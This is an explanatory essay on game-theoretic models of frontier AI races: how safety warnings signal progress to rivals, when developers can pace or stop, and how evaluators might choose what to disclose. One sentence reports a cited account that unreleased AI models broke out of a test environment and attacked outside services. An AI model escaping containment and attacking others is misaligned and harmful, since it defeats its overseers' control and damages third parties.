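On 7 April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also describes a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

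Anthropic gave technical details only of flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew in April. Anthropic gave access to the model only to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company added about 150 organisations.

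Competitors could judge Anthropic's progress from the test results in the announcement as well as from the flaws. The results showed that the model was far better at security work than Anthropic's next-best model and had the highest scores of any model so far on several coding tests.

A week later, its competitor OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work, and expanded a programme that gives verified users easier access to such tools. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls the new model OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but notes that the access programme had begun in February. OpenAI said it was preparing for its own more capable models, due over the next few months. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based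 marketing".

The timing suggests that OpenAI may have reacted to the announcement, but nobody outside the company knows what its schedule was before 7 April. Ding concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed that schedule. Also, a warning would be dangerous only if rivals responded by speeding up research on more powerful models, which is different from giving defenders better tools.

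### A rumour that started a research effort

There is better evidence that news of a competitor's progress can change a developer's plans, though it doesn't involve a safety warning. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI explains how it came to solve the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They began trying a new internal model on all the open ones, and the AI agents had a solution to Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started work.

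The rumour OpenAI responded to had overstated the progress made. OpenAI later learned that it was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about the Euler equations.

OpenAI also gives a second reason for the effort: its new model had just shown a sudden jump in performance. It might therefore have tried the problems soon anyway. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to the pair's approach after hearing of their work. The rumour affected OpenAI's work in both accounts, but they differ on whether it started that work or redirected it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a further concern about whether researchers can safely use a leading developer's tools for unpublished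 work.

### A laboratory, its defenders and a rival

Ding models a purer case than the Mythos announcement. In the model, a laboratory can prove that its system is dangerous without publishing anything about its general progress, so a rival has to infer that progress from the warning. The numbers below come from a hypothetical example, not from data.

The laboratory first tests its system, and one project in five yields proof of a dangerous capability. The laboratory also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has passed a technical milestone but a rival still has time to catch up. Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so 70% of laboratories with proof are advanced, compared with 10% of those without.

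A laboratory with proof of a flaw can publish a warning or stay silent, and a laboratory without proof cannot fake it. Preparing a warning has a cost because the laboratory may have to pay for independent checks or remove details that would help attackers. This cost is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 12. The laboratory's return from warning, *b*, includes its own benefit from a safer world and any outside reward. If it warns, defenders patch the flaw.

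The rival sees only whether there was a warning. It either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. If it accelerates, it gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It also loses 3 in either case, and another 3 if the danger is real, because the rival would also suffer in an accident. With no news at all, the rival puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 22%. It would then lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its planned pace.

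After a warning, the loss from accelerating rises to 6, which should make the rival more careful. But the warning also raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced. If that estimate is above 60%, the rival does better by accelerating, even though it fully believes the warning.

### Why advanced laboratories keep quiet, and rivals only sometimes respond

If every laboratory with proof published it, the rival would put the chance that it faced an advanced laboratory at 70% and would always accelerate. But laboratories can choose whether to publish, and the rival's acceleration hurts advanced ones more. It lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3, because that laboratory has a lead to protect, and any other laboratory's payoff by only 1.

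Suppose the return from warning is 4 and the rival always accelerates after a warning. An advanced laboratory would then warn only if preparing the warning costs less than 1, while any other laboratory would warn if it costs less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would therefore come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better not to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both types would warn equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would do better to accelerate.

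In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with proof of danger, those that are advanced then warn 18% of the time and those that are not warn 28% of the time. Exactly 60% of warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories, which makes the rival indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating. If preparing a warning costs 3, a laboratory that is not advanced publishes it, while an advanced laboratory with the same evidence stays silent.

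Ding shows that a company's decision whether to bring forward a training run can look much like chance to its rivals if acceleration costs some companies more than others. After a warning, those with spare computing power accelerate and the others don't, so a laboratory that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can only estimate the probability that the rival will accelerate.

### Rewarding laboratories that warn

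A government or foundation might offer to pay for more warnings. The table shows what happens as the return from warning rises. At a return of 0.75, the laboratory gets no outside reward.

| Return from warning | Projects that lead to a warning | Warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
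| 4 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

Patching after a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4. At a return of 4, the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points. Only 4.2% of projects lead to a warning, so the overall risk falls by 0.024 points. At a return of 7, the rival always accelerates, so each warning raises the risk by 1 point. Warnings have no net effect on risk at a return of 4.95.

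All these changes are small compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident when nobody can warn. Even if every laboratory with proof warned and no rival accelerated, the risk would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, because four in five projects have nothing to report.

A reward persuades some laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld, including advanced laboratories. This would make a warning a stronger sign of progress, but the rival responds by accelerating more often, which deters some of the advanced laboratories again. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60% for every return up to 6.6. An official who judged the reward by the published warnings would see more warnings of the same quality, from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss the faster race. Ding suggests comparing published warnings with confidential records of everything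 laboratories found.

### Telling defenders but not the rival

Now suppose the laboratory can also report to defenders in confidence, without the rival ever learning of it. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but avoids losing 3 if the rival would have accelerated after a public warning. It will therefore warn publicly only if the rival accelerates after at most one in twelve public warnings, or about 8%. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would gain nothing by responding to the remaining public warnings. The rival therefore accelerates after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024.

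Most of this improvement comes from the option to report confidentially rather than from the confidential reports themselves. Only about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the others still warn publicly. But because they could all switch, the rival has to hold back. Reporting then does less harm to laboratories of both kinds, so more of each kind report.

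The channel also makes large rewards much safer if public and confidential reports earn the same outside payment. At a return of 7 from public warnings, it would turn the 0.077-point rise into a 0.284-point fall.

The example also has an equilibrium in which every report is confidential. Accident risk then falls by 0.125 points, less than when laboratories use both channels but far more than with public warnings alone. Confidential reporting can be worse than public warning if it reaches too few defenders, for example when thousands of small organisations run the flawed software and must install the patch themselves.

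It is also hard to keep a secret from rivals who need to know it. Google, which develops competing models, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing because its software had to be secured too. Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws confidential but announced the capability to everyone, so in Ding's terms this was a public warning. The Navier–Stokes rumour is a further reason for caution, since news of a laboratory's progress may spread, perhaps in exaggerated form, even if the laboratory says nothing in public.

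### Why unpaid warnings lower the risk

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model if the laboratory's only benefit from them is protection against the accident. In the example, the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident. Patching lowers the chance of one by 3 percentage points, which is worth 0.75 to the laboratory. If the rival accelerates, the chance rises by 4 points, an expected loss of 1, and an advanced laboratory also loses 2 in business.

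A laboratory will warn only if the 0.75 outweighs the effort of preparing the warning plus the expected loss from its rival's acceleration. Both face the same accident, so a laboratory that warns anyway must expect the patches to lower the risk by more than acceleration raises it. With no outside reward, the rival accelerates after only 11% of warnings, and each warning lowers the risk by about 2.5 points on balance.

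Laboratories still warn too rarely because they ignore the benefit to everyone else. A modest reward for warning nearly doubles the reduction in risk, from 0.020 to 0.039 points. At this low return, there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody warns. If laboratories expect a rival to treat any warning as a sign of advanced progress and accelerate, even a laboratory with no lead to protect would lose 1 and gain only 0.75 by warning. Ding rules out this equilibrium by arguing that a rival should attribute an unexpected warning to a laboratory that is not advanced, since such a laboratory has more to gain by breaking the silence. This argument relies on a lot of reasoning by the laboratories, and the players in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment seemed to think only one or two steps ahead.

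The guarantee fails if the laboratory has other reasons to warn. With his remark about marketing, Altman in effect claimed that Anthropic had such reasons. Anthropic did have a commercial interest as well as a safety one, because it planned to charge Glasswing participants for the model once their free usage ran out. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover its announcement, but that isn't evidence that the announcement did harm. In the example, warnings lower the risk unless the laboratory's return from them is more than six times what its own safety is worth to it.

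It can also fail if the patches protect the laboratory's own customers while a faster race endangers other people, because the laboratory would count all of the benefit but ignore much of the harm. A laboratory may also send a warning it would have done better to withhold if it underestimates how strongly its rival will respond.

### When news of a lead discourages the rival

A rival that learns it is behind may also slow down. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent and can adjust their effort at any time. A firm with no breakthrough works less hard once it learns that its rival has made one, because it is less likely to win. A firm that has made one works harder once it learns that its rival has too, because whichever firm makes the next breakthrough wins.

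The size of these effects depends on how difficult the research is. If each firm can see the other's progress and the difficulty is 0.2 on Kocourek's scale, solving the equations shows that a firm cuts its effort by 29% when its rival pulls ahead and raises it by 36% when its rival draws level.

Kocourek then lets firms prove a breakthrough without giving away the technology, much as a rocket launch shows what a rocket can do but not how to build it. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival who is still a stage behind, but encourages one who has secretly caught up. It also puts the firm at a disadvantage, because the rival will then keep its own progress secret. Firms therefore reveal breakthroughs only when research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. They reveal them at once if a firm with no competitor would expect to earn less than about 26% of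 the patent's value after research costs and delays. If it would expect to earn more than about 35%, they never reveal them. In between, they reveal some breakthroughs and hide others.

Ding places two newer papers in this tradition. Kocourek and Kováč (2026), in a later paper with the same title, work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Strategic disclosure in R&D races*, study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose a milestone when news of the lead discourages the rival more than news of feasibility encourages it. The Navier–Stokes rumour may have influenced OpenAI mainly as evidence of feasibility. It suggested that problems which had defeated mathematicians for decades were now within reach, and OpenAI responded by trying all the open ones.

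These cases differ from Ding's in whether the rival can still contest the lead. Ding assumes that it can, so news that the laboratory is advanced makes accelerating more valuable. We can reverse this in the example by assuming that the rival cannot catch an advanced laboratory. Accelerating is then worth nothing against an advanced laboratory and 10 against any other. With no news, the rival would gain 4.2 on average by accelerating, so it does. After a warning, there is only a 30% chance that the laboratory is within reach, even if both types of laboratory warn equally often. Accelerating is then worth 3 and costs 6, so the rival keeps to its planned pace. Each warning now lowers accident risk by 7 points, 3 from the patches and 4 from the acceleration it prevents. If acceleration still hurts advanced laboratories most, they also become more likely to warn than other laboratories.

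The same pattern appears in Emery-Xu and colleagues' fully decisive race, where a visibly large gap lowers the risk. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) find that a technology leader can deter a follower's innovation by announcing a pending patent. Unlike a patent, however, a safety warning gives the laboratory no legal means of excluding a follower.

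The lead that Anthropic announced in April 2026 looks contestable, because the company itself predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". That prediction gave defenders a reason to hurry, but it equally gave a rival a reason to think it could catch up.

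## Watching a rival slow down: when hidden capabilities are the danger

The rival in Ding's model speeds up because it has learned how advanced a laboratory is. If it learned instead that the laboratory had slowed down, it might slow down too. A laboratory that slows down needs its rivals to see that it has, and it needs to see whether they do the same.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

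### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Repeated dealings can replace an enforceable agreement if each side notices cheating soon enough. Suppose the two fishers know where the shoal is and now meet every season. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both poach, and a lone poacher earns 4. Each values next season's earnings at 80% of this season's. Each cooperates until he discovers that the other has poached, then poaches every season after that.

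Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on, which adds up to 15. A fisher who starts poaching earns 4 a season until the other responds and 1 a season afterwards. Poaching is therefore worth 8 in total if the other responds after one season, 13.9 if he responds after four, and 15.1 if he responds after five. The fishers can keep cooperating as long as neither can poach unnoticed for more than four seasons. More generally, if they value next season at δ times this one and poaching goes unanswered for *k* seasons, cooperation lasts only if δ^*k* is at least one third.

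### A race that both firms would like to end

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places AI developers in the fishers' position, because no lab can risk slowing down alone. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a fisher wants to poach even when he is sure the other will cooperate. Hassabis, by contrast, described a firm that would rather stop if the others did. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms have this preference once the risk is high enough.

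Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology level and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still racing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race can run no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it expected its rival's technology to stay at its current level. Suppose both firms reach this point and one stops. The other sees that its rival's technology will now stay where it is, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither does better by going on. They also prove that the race always runs at least as far as a firm would go if its rival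 had never started.

The limit can still be dangerously high. In one example, two firms that see everything compete for shares of a prize, and the risk grows as the technology advances. With time measured in years, the firms stop after about a year if their shares are always equal, with a 22% chance of disaster along the way. If a one-year lead would give a firm 73% of the prize, they can race for 3.5 years, with a 78% chance of disaster.

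### Waiting for the other to stop

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In another of the paper's examples, a year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 65% and lowers its rival's by 22%. Each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. (These values break a condition on the discount rate that the paper states, but the payoffs stay finite without it.)

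Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit if both stop now, and 1.18 years if both race until disaster strikes. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets only 0.74 years, because the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice.

With a longer delay, endless racing is an equilibrium that makes disaster certain, but stopping together is also an equilibrium. Fifteen years is a very long time in a race that ends in disaster after one year on average, so slow detection alone is unlikely to be why firms never stop, at least in this example.

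A shorter delay creates a waiting game. Both firms want the race to end, but each would rather stop second, since the firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices. If the average delay is a tenth of a year, stopping second is worth 0.63 years of profit more than stopping first. If it is a hundredth of a year, the difference is only 0.07. Each month that both keep racing costs each firm about 0.6 years of profit, so holding out for long isn't worth it when detection is fast. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the race's limit is at most on the order of the average delay. Cutting a short delay to a tenth cuts their bound on the overshoot to about a tenth.

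### When faster news makes stopping harder

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. For the same example, the table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop. The middle column applies if the firms plan to stop together on a known date, and the last column applies if one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow.

| Average detection delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
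|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% |

Faster news that a rival has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes a joint stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses less by racing past the agreed date until it confirms that its rival has stopped.

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if it is shorter than about 6.7 months. Between those two lengths, neither way of stopping works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

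This reversal requires extreme distrust. With these numbers, it happens only if each firm thinks its rival is between 88% and 93% likely never to stop. If they trust each other more than that, faster detection never leaves racing as the only equilibrium. If each firm sees a 50% chance that its rival will never stop, and the delay averages three months, two firms that are willing to stop race to disaster less than 0.5% of the time in any equilibrium. The result is therefore a weak argument against better monitoring, unless developers think each other, or a foreign competitor, almost certain to keep racing.

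### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few current proposals ask developers to stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed, pause and resume whenever they like. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above this threshold, and firms that pace themselves stay exactly on it.

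Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If both firms switch from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. Comparing the risk from racing with these two amounts gives three cases:

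- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race and cannot sustain pacing, even if they see everything.
- If it is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Here "risk" means the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as it really is. In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, each firm's payoff is 16% higher if both pace than if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival never does, the firm's payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced.

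Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by following the threshold. With a constant rate of disaster, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find intolerable.

When one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, even in the pacing equilibrium. The leader waits for the follower only if the safety threshold isn't too far behind. A leader that paces therefore gives up its lead, which real developers may be unwilling to do.

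### Models that rivals have not seen

AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before anyone responds. The firm keeps this lead even if its rival then starts racing too.

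They prove that firms cannot pace if the risk is below the lower boundary, however short the lag, and can pace if it is above the upper boundary, however long the lag. Between the boundaries, they can pace only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, provided that the rate of disaster never rises above the upper boundary. The paper gives no numbers for this value, but its formula gives the following results for the example above with a constant rate of disaster.

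| Rate of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A racing firm can multiply its profit by 7.4 in one unit of time if its rival stands still. At a rate of 0.9, a cheating firm can gain a hidden lead of 0.30 units when the lag is at its critical value. These figures show how sharply the answer depends on the risk, but they are not estimates for real developers. Racing together also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

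In one-shot race models, ignorance of a rival's capability can make everyone safer. Disclosure reveals a capability that nobody can change, and a team that finds its rival close behind cuts corners. The results above differ because firms can keep adjusting their speed. Disclosure then also shows them whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace, and they can respond if it hasn't. The prospect of that response gives each firm a reason to comply.

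A public report on a developer's systems would provide both kinds of information. If firms have no understanding to enforce, or think the risk is too low to justify slowing down, the report may do little except show rivals how close they are.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Some evidence that hidden models matter comes from OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

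This is one company's account of its own productivity, and saving six months on some plans doesn't necessarily give it a six-month lead over rivals. But it exposes a gap in the model, where a hidden system earns nothing and poses no danger until its release. If a hidden system speeds up work on its successor, the lead from cheating can grow faster than the model allows, so the longest safe lag may be shorter. Hidden systems can also be dangerous before release. The think tank IFP describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A firm that fears such accidents has a reason to hold back even when nobody is monitoring it.

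The lag could also become much longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. They describe a debate that, as summarised in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), includes whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might protect the public from misuse, but rivals would never learn about those models from a release. In the model, firms could then pace only if they thought the risk was very high.

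### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international body able to slow frontier development, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't yet exist (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

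*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic adopted this first step without waiting for others. Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators could shorten or eliminate the lag between internal progress and its discovery, and so make pacing possible in more cases. Evaluators could also confirm compliance without publishing the details of a company's technology. Concern about revealing such details is also why states limit arms inspectors.

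Amodei also argues that developers can coordinate their pacing without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That is hard to reconcile with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. An agreement that preserved the leader's advantage would have to persuade followers to slow down while they were still behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk nevertheless responded favourably to the proposal. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

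In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

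Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models, over which the waits would total only 12 weeks. Anthropic's promise also covers work that competitors cannot see, so they have little reason to match it unless someone they trust confirms that Anthropic is keeping it.

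IFP recommends that the US government develop ways to verify such commitments, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully check. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation, much as they once used satellites to count missile silos. It would reserve pacing for automated research that crosses a defined threshold of severe risk.

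*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) goes further and proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Rivals would then see each model before it could contribute to the next one. But if a company's own staff considered a model unsafe, the company would have to either release it anyway or give up using it for that research. Embedded evaluators avoid that choice, but they shorten the lag only if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

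## Choosing what to reveal about AI capabilities: Bayesian persuasion

An evaluator with access to several AI developers would know how close the race between them is. It could reveal all, part, or none of what it knows. Information design is the study of how to choose in advance what to reveal to whom, in order to influence what the recipients do. Bayesian persuasion is its simplest case, with one sender and one receiver.

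In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a sender can persuade a rational receiver who knows he is trying to persuade her. In their model, before the sender learns the facts, he commits to a rule for what he will reveal. The receiver knows this rule, sees the message and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The laboratory in Ding's model, by contrast, decides whether to issue a warning after it has seen the evidence.

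### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think the chance of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

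If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

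Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor in only one way. The judge's possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how often she holds each, must average to her starting belief, or prior. Here she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and impossible in the rest, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it.

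### Close together or far apart

The same method can reduce corner-cutting in an AI race. The numbers here are illustrative. An evaluator knows whether two laboratories are close together or far apart, and wants to minimize corner-cutting on safety. We start with one laboratory. It gains 1 by cutting corners if the race is close and loses 1 if it isn't, so it cuts corners only if it thinks the race is more likely than not to be close.

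If the laboratory's prior for "close" is 0.3, the evaluator does best by staying silent, because the laboratory then never cuts corners. If the evaluator always published the truth, the laboratory would cut corners 30% of the time.

If the prior is 0.6, silence is the worst policy, because the laboratory always cuts corners. Under full disclosure, it cuts corners 60% of the time. But the evaluator can do much better by issuing an alert in a third of the cases where the race is close, and otherwise saying nothing. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

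| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Far apart | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Laboratory's belief in "close" | 1 | 0.5 | |

After an alert, the laboratory is certain that the race is close. With no alert, it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so it stays careful. Its beliefs average to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals its prior belief. Because the laboratory cuts corners only after an alert, corner-cutting falls to 20%.

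No rule can do better. When there is no alert, the laboratory stays careful only if the race is at least as likely to be far apart as close. The race is far apart in 40% of all cases and close in 60%, so the evaluator can hide a close race in at most 40% of all cases.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding the best rule is to graph the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, then draw the graph's concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that never passes below the graph and never bends upwards. The height of the envelope at the prior is the best average payoff the sender can get. Here the evaluator gets 1 if the laboratory is careful and 0 if it cuts corners, so the graph is flat at 1 up to a belief of 0.5 and then drops to 0. The envelope is also flat at 1 up to 0.5, but then falls in a straight line to 0 at a belief of 1. At a prior of 0.6 its height is 0.8, so under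 the best rule the laboratory cuts corners 20% of the time.

| Prior for "close" | Corner-cutting with silence | With full disclosure | With the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

These results depend on the laboratory switching abruptly at 0.5. If it instead cuts corners with a frequency equal to the square of its belief in "close", then at a prior of 0.6 silence leads to 36% corner-cutting and full disclosure to 60%, and silence is the best rule at every prior. If the frequency is the square root of the belief, silence leads to 77% at the same prior while full disclosure still leads to 60%, and full disclosure is the best rule at every prior. To choose a rule, an evaluator would need to know how laboratories respond to moderate changes in their beliefs, and there is little direct evidence on that.

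The rule also leaves the laboratory no better off than silence. Under silence, it always cuts corners and earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Under the best rule, it gains 1 when there is an alert, which happens 20% of the time, so its average is again 0.2. With full disclosure it would average 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to learn the truth from someone else.

### A rule without a lottery

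A public body could hardly admit to drawing lots over whether to issue a safety alert, but it doesn't need to if the gap between the laboratories varies in size. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 10 months, and the laboratory gains from cutting corners only if the gap is under 6 months. The evaluator could promise to announce every gap under 2 months and no others. If it announces nothing, the gap is between 2 and 10 months, with an even chance of being under 6. The laboratory therefore cuts corners only when a gap is announced, which is again 20% of the time.

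Coarse reporting of this kind is common. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of schools that use broad grades and agencies that score hospitals.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already reports coarsely on AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems but presents combined trends, and says it does not aim to compare particular models or developers. For example, it reports that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a way round one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier, but it names neither model. The public learns how fast the field is moving but not which developer is ahead. Before this report, AISI had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

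The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the report's aims as transparency, public understanding and responsible debate. AISI did not adopt this format to discourage racing. The report also includes one gap that matters to competitors, citing an outside estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

### Telling two laboratories different things

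With two laboratories, the evaluator must also decide whether to send both the same message. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a general tool for such problems, the Bayes correlated equilibrium. It is a rule that recommends an action to each player, depending on the state, and satisfies obedience constraints. These constraints require that no player can gain by disobeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the state and about what the others will do.

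Suppose both laboratories have a prior of 0.6 that the race is close and the same payoffs as before. If the evaluator uses the best rule from the one-laboratory example and makes its alerts public, both laboratories cut corners 20% of the time and both are careful otherwise. The evaluator could instead send alerts privately. When the race is close, it would alert only the first laboratory, only the second, or neither, each with probability 1/3. Each laboratory would still receive an alert 20% of the time and otherwise believe the race is close with probability 0.5, so the obedience constraints hold.

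| Evaluator's policy | At least one laboratory cuts corners | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100% | 100% |
| Full public disclosure | 60% | 60% |
| Public alerts | 20% | 20% |
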